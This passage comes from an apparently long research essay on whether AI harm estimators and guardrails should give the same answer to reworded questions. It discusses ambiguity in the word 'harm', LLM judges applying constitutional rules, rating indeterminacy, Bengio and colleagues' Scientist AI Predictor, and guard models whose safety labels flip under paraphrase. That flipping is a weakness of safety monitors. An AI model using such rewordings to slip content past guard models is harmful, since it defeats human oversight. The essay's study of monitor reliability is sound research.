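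EFSA is just as strict about answers. An assessor who writes "likely" must add the range 66–90%, and one who can't rule out any part of the scale from 0 to 100% reports the question as inconclusive. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, the longer document that supports the guidance, doubts about what the question means fall outside the analysis and so don't go into the probability. Assessors refer them to the decision-makers for clarification, which may take several rounds of discussion. The guidance remains in use, and EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments*, a web page for the public, presents a tutorial on it from August 2023.

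This practice is good support for half of the ambiguity view. People whose job is to estimate harm would decline to give a number for "Will this cause harm?" as it stands, but they also wouldn't give 0.01 for one wording and 0.21 for another. They would ask for the question to be clarified, and two assessors who silently answered different versions of it would be making the mistake the procedure is meant to prevent. A guardrail that checks thousands of actions can't send every query back to a person, but its operator could define "harm" once, before the system starts. That would deal with the ambiguity without relying on the spread to reveal it.

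### Five judges and 56 rules

He et al. measured how much room written rules for AI leave for interpretation. They took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2023. In constitutional AI training, a model critiques and compares responses according to such principles, and developers use the results to train it. The researchers turned each principle into a plain rule, such as one requiring a response to "minimize overall threats to humanity". Five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. The judges always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling does not explain their disagreements.

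For each conversation, the researchers measured disagreement by the entropy of the verdicts,

*H* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the share of judges who gave verdict *y*. With five judges, entropy is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For two rules the figure was above 85%. One requires a response to recognize a right to equality and protection from discrimination, and the other requires it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

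Courts face similar problems with statutes and have developed principles for interpreting them. He et al. adapted 12 of these principles as instructions, including a narrow strategy, which keeps to the text, and a broad one, which looks to the rule's purpose. They tested the strategies on the five rules that divided the judges most, using 5,000 conversations. Giving all five judges the same strategy usually reduced disagreement. With no strategy, entropy was the highest or close to the highest for every rule. Many strategies helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

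The researchers also tried to make the rules themselves clearer. A single judge model followed each of the 12 strategies in turn, acting as 12 interpreters, and a smaller model rewrote the five rules the interpreters disagreed on most. One rewriting method repeatedly generated revisions and kept the version with the least disagreement. The other trained the smaller model with rewards for agreement and for staying close to the original text. The table shows the average entropy over 5,000 new conversations, with the rules shortened.

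| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |
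| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |

An entropy of 0.413 is about what would result if one of the 12 disagreed with the rest in every conversation. After the revision, disagreement on that rule was rare.

The torture rule is a convincing case of ambiguity. A reply with a cake recipe neither opposes torture nor promotes it, and reasonable interpreters could differ over whether it obeys a rule to oppose torture. The revised rule settles this, because the recipe clearly doesn't condone torture. It also requires less than the original, although most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that a more consistent rule may not be what the rule's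 author intended.

The improvement in the first rule is harder to attribute to clearer wording. "Global risks and harm" seems no more definite than "overall threats", yet entropy fell by 92%. A rule that nearly every reply obeys, or nearly every reply breaks, will cause little disagreement however unclear its wording. Some of the fall may therefore have come from making the rule easier to apply to ordinary conversations without making its meaning any clearer. The test also used only one judge model, so the five models on the original panel might still disagree about the revised rules.

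### What a forced choice conceals

The usual way to check a model judge is to compare its verdicts with human ratings. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to this check when an item has several correct ratings, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Rating indeterminacy, their term for this condition, arises when the rating criteria have more than one valid interpretation, so that a careful rater could consider two or more answers reasonable. Most rating tasks still make people choose one.

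*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, contains a formal model of the problem. Each rater has a response set, meaning all the options that the rater would endorse after careful thought. Let *θ* be the distribution of these sets among raters. Errors of attention, described by a matrix *E*, change the sets that raters report, and a second matrix *F* describes how they pick one option when they have to. The distribution of recorded answers is then

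*O* = *F*(*Eθ*).

The model therefore separates three causes of variation in the answers: real differences of interpretation, mistakes, and how people choose when they find more than one answer acceptable.

In the pump example, suppose 60% of raters answer "yes" when asked whether the shutdown will cause harm. It could be that 60% are sure it will and 40% are sure it won't. It could also be that every rater thinks both answers are reasonable, depending on what "harm" means, and 60% happen to choose "yes". In general, if a share *a* of raters accept only "yes", a share *c* accept both answers, and those who accept both choose "yes" with probability *f*, the share of "yes" answers is *a* + *fc*, and many combinations of these values give 0.60. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters make no mistakes, nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the task is fully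 specified. In this example, a "maybe" option, chosen by everyone who accepts both answers, would be enough to recover them.

The lost information can change which judge looks best. In a case study with online comments, human raters chose among "very toxic", "toxic", and an option that combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". The data do not show what share of the raters who chose the last option would also have accepted "toxic", so Guerdan and colleagues tried several values. If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the raters' decision to allow or block a comment 61% of the time, and Mistral Small 6%. If 30% would have, the figures were 55% and 84%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first in both cases on the standard check, agreement with the most common rating.

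The final version of Guerdan and colleagues' paper covers 11 real rating tasks and 9 commercial models. They found that the standard forced-choice check sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. On the ambiguity view, any test that compares harm estimates with a single correct label may have a similar problem, because an estimator could score lower for giving an answer that many raters also considered reasonable.

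A harm estimate is less restrictive than a forced choice between "yes" and "no", since an estimator can give any number between 0 and 1. But one number can't convey everything in a response set. An estimate of 0.11 for the pump doesn't show whether the question has two readings, or what the probability is under each.

### Whether one model's spread measures the ambiguity

The main objection to the ambiguity view is that, although questions about harm are often ambiguous, one model's spread across wordings does not necessarily measure that ambiguity. When He and colleagues measured disagreement about a rule, they kept its wording fixed and varied the model or the interpretive strategy. Guerdan and colleagues also kept the question fixed and examined how people and models rated it. Neither study gave one model several strict paraphrases and compared the spread in its answers with the question's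 ambiguity.

Ambiguity and wording sensitivity can easily occur separately. The steady estimator has a spread of 0 on the pump query, even though the query is as ambiguous for it as for the others. Weng and colleagues found that many changes of verdict after rewording occurred in clear cases. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that model judges grade inconsistently across repeated runs even when the wording stays the same. The formal model of human ratings suggests that interpretation and error are hard to separate because the recorded answers combine them, and the answers alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

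Even disagreement between models can be a misleading sign of ambiguity, as the rule about equality shows. The five judges failed to agree on it in more than 85% of conversations, so by that measure it may be one of the most ambiguous of the 56 rules. But when He and colleagues gave the 12 strategies to one of those judges, Qwen2.5-32B, the equality rule was the most stable. Its maximum entropy, using the strategies that produced the most disagreement, was 0.029, compared with 0.536 for a rule about existential risks. Perhaps the models differ over whether a reply on an unrelated subject can comply, and each keeps to its own answer whatever strategy it receives. Two sensible measures of ambiguity therefore put the same rule near opposite ends of the scale. A spread across paraphrases is a less direct measure than either, so it needs separate evidence that it reflects ambiguity.

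### A model that learned from many speakers

The best reply is that language models learn from text by many people, who use "harm" in different ways. In accident reports it usually means injury, while in a letter to an insurer it may include lost income. A query phrased like one kind of text could lead the model to use the meaning common in that kind of text. The estimator would then answer each wording as a typical writer of that wording would have meant it. The variation in its estimates across wordings would reflect real differences in usage, much as the answers in a survey of those writers would.

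He and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. They found cases in which the narrow and broad strategies gave opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict each model gave without instructions. All five models favoured the broad interpretation on average. But most favoured the narrow one for a rule about avoiding toxicity, racism, sexism and "other forms of harm", while the broad one dominated for a rule about existential risks. A model can evidently interpret some rules more broadly than others without being told to. They also suggest that a model told to "minimize harm" might switch unpredictably between counting only physical harm and including emotional or reputational harm, which is close to what the switching estimator does. But they did not test this, and the rules they compared differed in content as well as wording.

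One difficulty is that the reply can explain almost any result. If an estimator gives weight *w* to reading B, its estimate for the pump is 0.01 + 0.20*w*. The scattered estimator's answers of 0.02, 0.07, 0.14 and 0.21 correspond to weights of 0.05, 0.30, 0.65 and 1, which even average to the correct weight, 0.50. Any estimate between 0.01 and 0.21 fits some weight, so a good fit is no evidence that the estimates reflect different readings.

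The scattered estimator can be right only if people who ask "Will shutting off the town's water pump for two hours cause harm?" almost always mean physical injury, and people who ask "Is a two-hour shutdown of the town's water pump going to cause harm?" always mean material loss. That is hard to believe, and the evidence for it would have to come from what people mean when they ask. If it were true, the wording would indicate which kind of harm the asker meant, and the defence would again have to deny that the four wordings are strict paraphrases, as it does against the sure-loss argument.

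The average also depends on which wordings the tester chooses. Suppose three of the four wordings led the switching estimator to reading B and only one to reading A. Its average would be 0.16, just above the guardrail's threshold, although the two readings are equally plausible. The spread would still be 0.20, even if only one wording in a hundred led to reading A. At best, the spread measures how far apart the readings are. To learn how plausible each reading is, the tester would need wordings that represent how people ask the question.

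The estimator must also be accurate under whichever reading it uses, or its errors will add to the spread. If ambiguity is the only cause, queries that specify physical injury should all get 0.01, however they are phrased. The new wording in the revised rules of He and colleagues greatly reduced disagreement, which is an encouraging parallel, but the disagreement was between strategies that the researchers had imposed.

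The view also has to explain why GPT-5.6-sol, the larger model, did not change its verdicts beyond the background rate when Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy. One possible explanation is that a written policy settles much of what counts as unsafe, which leaves less room for different readings. That explanation would fail if equally capable models also gave steady estimates when asked about harm without a policy, because the estimates would have stopped varying even though the word "harm" was as unclear as before.

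## The view that ambiguity belongs inside each estimate, not between estimates

On the mixture view, "harm" has several readings, as the ambiguity view holds, and strict paraphrases should get equal estimates, as the error view holds. The mixture view also specifies what the shared estimate should be, which the sure-loss argument could not do.

### The ideal answer to an ambiguous query

Suppose an ideal estimator has all the available evidence about the town but does not know which reading of "harm" the asker meant. For a wording *w* and a reading *z*, let *p*(*z* | *w*) be the probability that someone who uses that wording means that reading, and let *p*(harm | *z*) be the probability of harm on that reading. The ideal answer is

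*m*(*w*) = Σ *p*(*z* | *w*) × *p*(harm | *z*),

where the sum runs over all the readings. This is the mixture estimate, written to show that wording can affect it only through the weights.

The formula assumes that the wording contains no further evidence about the world. The question "Will shutting off the town's failing water pump cause harm?" violates that assumption because "failing" gives new information about the pump, which a good estimator would take into account.

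By definition, *p*(*z* | *w*) is the same for all strict paraphrases of a query, and *p*(harm | *z*) does not depend on the wording. Each term in the sum is therefore the same across these paraphrases, and so is *m*(*w*). The paraphrases share one ideal answer however ambiguous the query is, even if it has two hundred readings.

Rewordings that are nearly strict paraphrases should get nearly equal estimates. If a rewording of the pump query moved a tenth of the total weight from physical injury to material loss, the ideal answer would rise by 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.02. The rewording would have to move all the weight to justify the switching estimator's jump from 0.01 to 0.21.

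### What the spread is made of

Any estimate *q*(*w*) is the ideal answer plus an error: *q*(*w*) = *m*(*w*) + *e*(*w*). For two strict paraphrases *w* and *w*′, the ideal answers cancel when we subtract one estimate from the other:

*q*(*w*) − *q*(*w*′) = *e*(*w*) − *e*(*w*′).

All of the spread across strict paraphrases therefore comes from differences in error, even when the query is very ambiguous. The table applies this to the pump estimators and to a new one, the narrow estimator, which always takes "harm" to mean physical injury and so always gives 0.01.

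| Estimator | Errors on wordings 1 to 4 | Average error | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | −0.10, −0.10, +0.10, +0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Steady | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scattered | −0.09, −0.04, +0.03, +0.10 | 0 | 0.0052 |
| Narrow | −0.10, −0.10, −0.10, −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The two readings of the pump query, at 0.01 and 0.21, each lie 0.10 from their average, so the variance between them is 0.10², or 0.01. Someone who used variance across wordings to measure ambiguity would find this full amount with the switching estimator, about half of it with the scattered one and none with the other two, although all four face the same ambiguous query.

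The switching estimator's variance matches the variance between the readings because it picks one reading for each wording, picks each reading as often as it should, and then answers correctly. Its spread carries information about the ambiguity, but only someone who knew how the estimator worked could use that information. A wide spread in such an estimator is also a sign of too little computation, because considering more readings would make it steadier. If it drew *k* readings at random for each query and averaged the results, its variance would fall to 0.01/*k*, and the chance that the guardrail blocked the shutdown would fall from 50% with one reading to 31% with four and 2% with 25.

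Averaging also gives more accurate answers than guessing which reading the asker meant. Accuracy can be measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better. Suppose a referee settles each pump query by the reading the asker meant, and askers mean each reading half the time, whatever wording they use. The steady estimator then has an expected score of 0.0979, and the switching estimator, which often answers the wrong question, has 0.1079. An estimator that always knew what the asker meant would get 0.0879. Compared with averaging, guessing the reading raises the expected score by 0.01 and knowing it lowers the score by 0.01, and both differences equal the variance between the readings. Ambiguity therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the steady estimator's expected score, and the rest comes from chance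 in the world.

A single answer of 0.11 still doesn't show the two figures behind it, which is the ambiguity view's objection. But an operator can get both figures without a spread of estimates by clarifying the query. The steady estimator will give 0.01 if the query specifies physical injury and 0.21 if it specifies material loss.

### How Scientist AI would handle ambiguity

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues propose that Scientist AI average over theories and also over the possible interpretations of an instruction. They consider it arbitrary and overconfident to choose one of two equally good explanations. They argue that ordinary training gives a model little reason to average, since a model that puts all its belief in one of several equally good explanations scores as well as a model that considers them all. This could produce a switching estimator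 or a narrow one.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* puts the ambiguity into the estimator's theories, each of which covers both what will happen and how likely the outcome is to count as harm. Two theories could make the same predictions about the town's water, clinic and bakery but give different probabilities that a lost morning's trade is harm. If each theory had a posterior probability (its probability given the data) of 0.5, their harm estimates would average 0.11. Bengio and colleagues assume that the posterior encodes all ambiguity about harm in this way.

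That assumption covers a lot. Their list of open problems includes how to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into a variable that can have a probability. They consider it impractical for people to label enough examples, and suggest that a model could learn to interpret sentences as formal variables, with a distribution over formal interpretations to capture the ambiguity. That distribution is *p*(*z* | *w*), which the mixture view depends on and which they do not yet know how to compute.

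*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes a Predictor that works with a vast set of variables, each named by a sentence. A variable has the value 1 if its sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Only a valid statement, one that asserts something true or false about the world, can name a variable. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is valid. "Red is the best color" is not, but it can become valid with more context, such as whose preference it describes. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor receives the sentence about rain in Montreal and returns a probability, such as 0.05.

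Each reading of an ambiguous sentence can be true or false even if nobody knows which one the asker meant, so an ambiguous sentence can still pass this test. The design deals with ambiguity through semantic coverage. A Predictor has semantic coverage if it does not confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data prove that reading wrong. Any remaining ambiguity then shows up as uncertainty in its answer. The switching estimator lacks coverage because each of its answers rules out one reading. The narrow estimator also lacks it, at least for askers who mean material loss.

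Coverage alone allows answers other than 0.11. The scattered estimator's answers of 0.07 and 0.14 both leave room for both readings. To count as accurate, a Predictor must also approach the correct posterior, which is a single number, and have epistemic caution, meaning that it is not nearly certain when the posterior is not. For a tolerance *ρ*, an estimate below *ρ*/2 fails if the posterior is above *ρ*, and a matching rule applies near 1. With a tolerance of 0.10 and a posterior of 0.11, an estimate of 0.01 fails and an estimate of 0.21 does not, although both are wrong by 0.10. This asymmetry makes sense for a harm estimator, because the failures are underestimates that could let a dangerous action through. Bengio and colleagues prove that these failures become rare across queries as training continues if the Predictor converges to the posterior, though any particular query could still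 be an exception.

They also argue that coverage makes a guardrail stricter, since a hazardous reading raises the estimated risk even if other readings are harmless. For the pump, the material-loss reading raises the estimate from 0.01 to 0.11, but the guardrail still allows the shutdown and would block it only if that reading had a weight above 0.70. A more dangerous reading would need less weight. If the probability of material loss were 0.90, a weight of 0.16 would be enough. An operator who wants to block every action that is too risky on any plausible reading needs an upper bound, because an average can hide the risk.

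### Who sets the weights

The pump example stipulates equal weights, but a real estimator has to get its weights from somewhere, and watching the town would not help. Bayes' rule changes the relative weights of two theories only if they predict different observations. Theories that differ only on whether lost trade is "harm" predict the same events, so their relative weights would not change however long the estimator watched. Bengio and colleagues note the same problem with two theories, one in which the harm variable means that harm has occurred and one in which it means that someone has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, observations cannot change the theories' relative weights.

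The starting weights come from the prior, the probabilities that an estimator uses before it has any data. In the original Scientist AI proposal, the prior probability of a theory falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to state it. If each extra bit halves the probability and "any material loss" takes three more bits to define than "physical injury", the starting weights would be 1/9 for material loss and 8/9 for physical injury, and the estimate for the pump would be 0.03 instead of 0.11. The length of a definition is a poor reason to give the bakery less weight. That length also depends on the language in which the theories are written, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language is an important question.

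What people write is better evidence, because different theories about the meaning of "harm" predict different uses of the word. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes that the AI consider every plausible interpretation of harm in light of all the human culture in its data. People might first clarify which kinds of harm they care about, through a democratic process or a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Bengio would not ask people to label examples of harm, because a model could too easily overfit them.

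This would probably work well for learning what people usually mean. But how often people use a word in some sense does not show how much weight a guardrail should give that sense. If "harm" meant injury in 90% of texts, the estimate for the pump would again be 0.03. That might be a good prediction of what a random asker means, but the operator could still care about the bakery. If the asker has no settled meaning in mind, *p*(*z* | *w*) is not the probability of any fact, and the weights amount to a policy on how much each kind of loss should count.

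The Predictor's designers leave that policy to people. In *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues call the choice of harmful event a very difficult normative decision. They suggest that a definition of harm that could withstand a capable system's search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But they argue that the definition does not need to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. This is a good defence of the Predictor, whose training does not reward it for avoiding the chosen harm, but it is much less help to the pump's operator, who needs the guardrail to make the right decision.

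### Whether a borderline case has a truth value

Vagueness is harder to fit into the design than ambiguity. People may agree about the state of a resident's blistered hand and still disagree about whether the blister is an injury. If there is no further fact to discover, a probability of 0.5 that it is an injury is not an estimate of anything.

Some philosophers, known as epistemicists, hold that "injury" has a precise boundary that nobody can locate. On their view, the sentence about the blister is true or false, and the Predictor can be uncertain about it in the usual way. Others hold that sentences about borderline cases are neither true nor false. If they are right, such a sentence is not a valid statement, and the Predictor has no variable for it.

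Bengio and colleagues answer a related objection, that their design has to take sides on whether contested claims can be true or false. Their reply relies on how they prepare the training data. If the bakery's owner tells a newspaper that an earlier shutdown caused harm, the data record that the owner made this claim, with its source and date. Whether the claim is true is a separate variable that the Predictor has to estimate. People can agree that someone said "torture is wrong" even if they disagree about whether moral claims can be true. They restrict their accuracy argument to claims that have a definite truth value, and they say that the Predictor is not guaranteed to converge to moral truth.

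The reply settles how contested claims enter the data, but a guardrail needs an estimate of whether harm will occur, not of whether someone will say that it did. The operator could instead ask whether most residents will say that the shutdown caused harm, which has a true-or-false answer. But that answer would only be a forecast of opinion, and the purpose of separating claims from facts was to get beyond what people say.

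It would be better to treat each cut-off for "injury" as a separate reading, which makes *m*(*w*) well defined again. Someone still has to choose the weights for these cut-offs, and the choice can decide whether the pump is shut down. The figure of 0.01 for physical injury leaves out blisters. Suppose the probability of a blister or something worse is 0.31, and cut-offs low enough to include blisters get a tenth of the injury reading's weight. The probability on that reading rises to 0.04, and the mixture estimate rises from 0.11 to 0.125. If those cut-offs got more than about 27% of the injury reading's weight, the guardrail would block the shutdown.

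### Two sentences, two variables

The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI was for a system that estimates probabilities of events, not of the sentences describing them. In the formal framework of *Safety from Honesty*, however, each sentence has its own variable. "Shutting off the pump will cause harm" and "Harm will result from shutting off the pump" have different variables, and nothing in the definitions makes them equal. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about causal models, which are programs that describe how some variables determine others. Two programs can look different and mean the same thing, and the Predictor has to learn when they do. For an ideal estimator, it follows from the definition that *m*(*w*) is equal across strict paraphrases, but the Predictor has to learn which sentences are strict paraphrases.

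Probability theory does limit how far apart the estimates can be. For any two statements *s* and *t*,

|*P*(*s*) − *P*(*t*)| ≤ *P*(*s* and *t* have different truth values).

A coherent estimator that gives 0.01 to one pump statement and 0.21 to the other must assign at least a 20% probability to one being true and the other false. If it assigns a 99% probability to the statements meaning the same thing, its estimates can differ by no more than 0.01. An estimator that identifies the statements as paraphrases when asked, but still gives them 0.01 and 0.21, is therefore inconsistent with its own answer about their meaning.

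Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn what sentences mean through semantic anchoring. A variable for an unobserved fact gets its meaning from all the records it helps explain, including paraphrases, translations, measurements, contradictions and claims by different people. If two sentences appear alongside the same facts in many records, one shared meaning explains those records more briefly than two separate meanings. A variable with an odd private meaning would need a longer description, so it would have to explain the data better to compensate.

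This is a plausible account of how the Predictor would learn that two pump statements with different grammar are equivalent. The word "harm" is more difficult because the records disagree. A newspaper may report that a shutdown harmed the town, while a safety inspector with the same facts writes that it did not. A single variable for harm would explain these records badly. Separate variables for injury and lost trade, combined with an account of what each speaker meant, would explain them better. Anchoring could therefore lead the Predictor to the readings that the mixture view needs. But it would also make the meaning of "harm" depend on the speaker, and the guardrail's question is stated as a plain fact, with no speaker. Unless the context given with the query identifies the asker, it is unclear whose usage should set the weights.

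### An assumption that needs testing

In their accuracy argument, Bengio and colleagues assume, rather than show, that with enough data and computation the trained Predictor will have semantic coverage of the statements that matter. They note that existing language models already understand language well, but concede that this does not guarantee that a variable has the intended meaning. The label flips in guard models justify that concession, though the larger model that Weng and colleagues tested was steadier, which is more encouraging. Neither result is direct evidence about the Predictor, because its designers do not plan to start from a pretrained language model.

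The authors propose testing any future version of the Predictor with pairs of closely matched queries. Some tests would check that its estimates stay the same after paraphrase or translation, and others that its estimates are consistent when one statement contradicts another or follows from it. A paraphrase test would catch the switching and scattered estimators but not the narrow estimator, which misreads all four pump wordings in the same way.

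The paper also addresses mistakes that remain after training. Its safety argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors, so an isolated misreading should not be enough to cause one. But if the Predictor reads "harm" too narrowly, that mistake affects every guardrail query that contains the word. The paper accepts that a systematic misreading could be dangerous if it helped the harmful event get past the guardrail, but argues that such misreadings should be rare, partly because they would tend to conflict with the relations between statements that training enforces.

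Whether the narrow estimator would run into such a conflict depends on which relations the training includes. It treats paraphrases consistently, and its reading fits accident reports well, but a query that connects lost trade to harm would reveal how narrow that reading is. If the context states that the bakery will certainly lose a morning's trade, and that this has no bearing on injuries, the probability of material loss is 1. An estimator that gives both readings equal weight should then raise its answer from 0.11 to 0.505, while the narrow estimator would still give 0.01.

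## Which rewordings ask the same question

The larger the share of everyday rewordings that are strict paraphrases, the stronger the case that wording sensitivity reflects estimator error rather than real ambiguity. Strict paraphrases share one ideal answer, but a tester can use this fact only if they can tell which rewordings are strict. A tester who treats too many rewordings as strict will record correct answers as errors.

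### Three standards of equivalence

Under the loosest standard, two wordings count as the same question if a model judges their meanings similar. The model may convert each sentence into a list of numbers and measure how close the lists are, or it may answer whether the two sentences mean the same thing. Both methods are practical for thousands of pairs. But a series of small changes, each judged similar, can add up to a different question. "Cause harm" may be close enough to "do harm", "do harm" to "do damage", and "do damage" to "break something", yet replacing "cause harm" with "break something" changes the question.

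Mutual entailment is stricter, because it requires that if either statement is true, the other must be true too. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, the psychologists Sher and McKenzie call this logical equivalence and describe it as the usual standard in research on framing, the study of how descriptions affect choices. If the sentences are ambiguous, a tester has to check entailment separately for each reading.

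The strictest standard is strict paraphrase, which requires two wordings to have the same readings with the same weights. A pair can pass mutual entailment and still fail this standard. "Will shutting off the pump cause harm?" and "Will anyone be harmed by shutting off the pump?" can both be about injury (reading A) or material loss (reading B). But "anyone" draws attention to people, which may make injury the more natural reading of the second question. If the weight on injury rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the ideal answer would fall from 0.11 to 0.07.

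The table compares five rewordings with the original pump query. The weights are invented, and the similarity column is a guess at what a typical model would accept.

| Will a two-hour shutdown of the pump … | Similar meaning | Mutual entailment | Equal weights | Weight on injury | Ideal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| result in harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| cause anyone to be harmed? | Yes | Yes | No | 0.7 | 0.07 |
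| hurt anyone? | Yes | No | No | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| do damage? | Yes | No | No | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| be unsafe? | Probably | No | No | – | – |

"Hurt anyone" fails mutual entailment because a baker who loses a morning's trade is harmed on reading B but not hurt in the usual sense. "Do damage" fails on reading A because few people would call a broken wrist damage. "Be unsafe" has no ideal answer in the table because it refers to a risk rather than an outcome. A shutdown with a 1% chance of injury might be unsafe even if nobody is injured, so the answer depends mostly on whether 1% is acceptable. EFSA's assessors remove "safe" from their questions for much the same reason.

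Across the first four rewordings, a perfect estimator would give correct answers ranging from 0.03 to 0.19. That spread of 0.16 is nearly as wide as the scattered estimator's spread of 0.19.

### How experiments check their paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos used a similarity standard in their study of guard models. The same model wrote and filtered the paraphrases, so it could easily miss the same distinction both times. They tested its judgement on 1,379 sentence pairs from a benchmark in which people had rated similarity from 0 to 5. They counted a rating of 4 or more as a match, although 4 means "very similar" with minor differences. The model accepted 301 pairs, of which 193 (64%) were matches. Accepting only pairs on which the model was at least 98% confident raised this share above 90%, but it left 24 pairs and missed more than nine-tenths of the matches.

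The 64% figure probably makes the filter look worse than it was. Only about a quarter of the benchmark pairs matched, whereas most model-written paraphrases should match. The filter wrongly accepted about 10% of the pairs that did not match. At that rate, if 90% of the candidate paraphrases were good, about 98% of those it kept would be good. However, a single bad paraphrase could flip a label. If each response had ten paraphrases and 2% of all paraphrases were bad, about 18% of responses would have at least one bad paraphrase.

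Some of the published rewordings change the meaning. "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and LLaMA Guard 8B's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The original excludes everyone, while the rewording excludes only people without permission. In another example, a demand to seclude people with mental disabilities became a recommendation to separate them for their own protection, and the score rose from 0.26 to 0.87. The second version is milder but still objectionable, so the guard model was probably wrong to pass it. These examples come from a test with unusual styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. If the ordinary paraphrases also softened the originals, that could explain part of the high flip rate among responses confidently rated unsafe.

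The study's opening pair is not strictly equivalent either, because neither sentence entails the other. "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" implies that the request was unsafe, but someone might say "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" because they lack information.

This difference in meaning does not justify the guard model's very different scores. Guard models have instructions to judge only the response, and declining to answer is safe whatever the reason. When two sentences require the same verdict, a label flip is an error even if they are not paraphrases. The implication about the request also doesn't seem enough to explain a low score. In the hand-checked set of refusals, LLaMA Guard 8B gave an average score of 0.999 to "I cannot engage in harmful discussions" followed by an offer of other help.

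In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to control what a paraphrase changes. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 make one kind of change at a time, then checked that each paraphrase followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded realistic. For meaning, they required a similarity score of at least 0.75, a cutoff they chose by comparing scores with human judgements. People annotated 4,452 of the paraphrases. The table gives the agreement between two annotators (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and the share of automatically accepted paraphrases that people also considered valid.

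| Change | Agreement, GPT-4o | Agreement, DeepSeek | Accepted paraphrases that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 89% |
| Synonyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 67% |
| Active or passive voice | 0.51 | 0.33 | 43% |
| Formal style | 0.79 | 0.75 | 93% |
| African American English | 0.45 | 0.59 | 83% |

Synonym substitution is the type of rewording that matters most for harm queries, because it includes replacing "harm" with "damage". It is also the type on which the annotators agreed least. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural, so the low agreement does not prove that meanings changed. But even a careful attempt to preserve meaning can alter what a sentence suggests. The instructions for synonyms gave "Chris is slim" and "Chris is skinny" as a model pair, although "skinny" may offend someone who would be pleased to be called "slim".

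Measuring each type of rewording separately revealed effects that an average would hide. On a test of social bias, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose by 1.92% with formal wording and fell by 1.6% with synonyms, while the average change over all five types was only −0.12%. One of the largest effects was a drop of nearly 12% in Gemma 3 12B's accuracy in abstract algebra when the questions switched between active and passive voice. This drop is hard to interpret because the filter for that change accepted more invalid paraphrases than valid ones when Chataigner and colleagues tested it on other material. The model may have struggled with the grammar, or it may have correctly answered a question whose meaning had changed.

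### Wording as evidence

A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, because the listener also learns which one the speaker chose. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call descriptions information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from that choice. They argue that rationality requires invariance (responding the same way to both descriptions) only when the descriptions are information equivalent. This seriously challenges the error view, which starts from invariance.

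The argument is a short application of Bayes' rule. Suppose a speaker can use description *A* or description *B*, and is more likely to use *A* when some condition *C* holds. Then

*P*(*C* | speaker says *A*) > *P*(*C* | speaker says *B*),

even if *A* and *B* are true in exactly the same circumstances. A listener who cares about *C* should therefore respond differently to the two descriptions.

Sher and McKenzie tested whether speakers behave this way by asking people to roll a six-sided die six times and report the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When three of the six rolls came up black, 83% of people reported the number of black rolls if black was the rarer colour on the die, compared with 36% if it was the more common one. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected. A listener who considered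 both dice equally likely could infer a 70% probability that black was the rarer colour from the report "black three out of six times", and a 21% probability from the equivalent report about white.

Speakers also reveal their opinions through their choice of wording. People who read about an excellent research team were much more likely to report its success rate than people who read about a terrible one with the same record. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar explanation for why people prefer beef labelled "75% lean" to beef labelled "25% fat". The first label suggests that the beef is leaner than usual, and the second suggests that it is fattier than usual.

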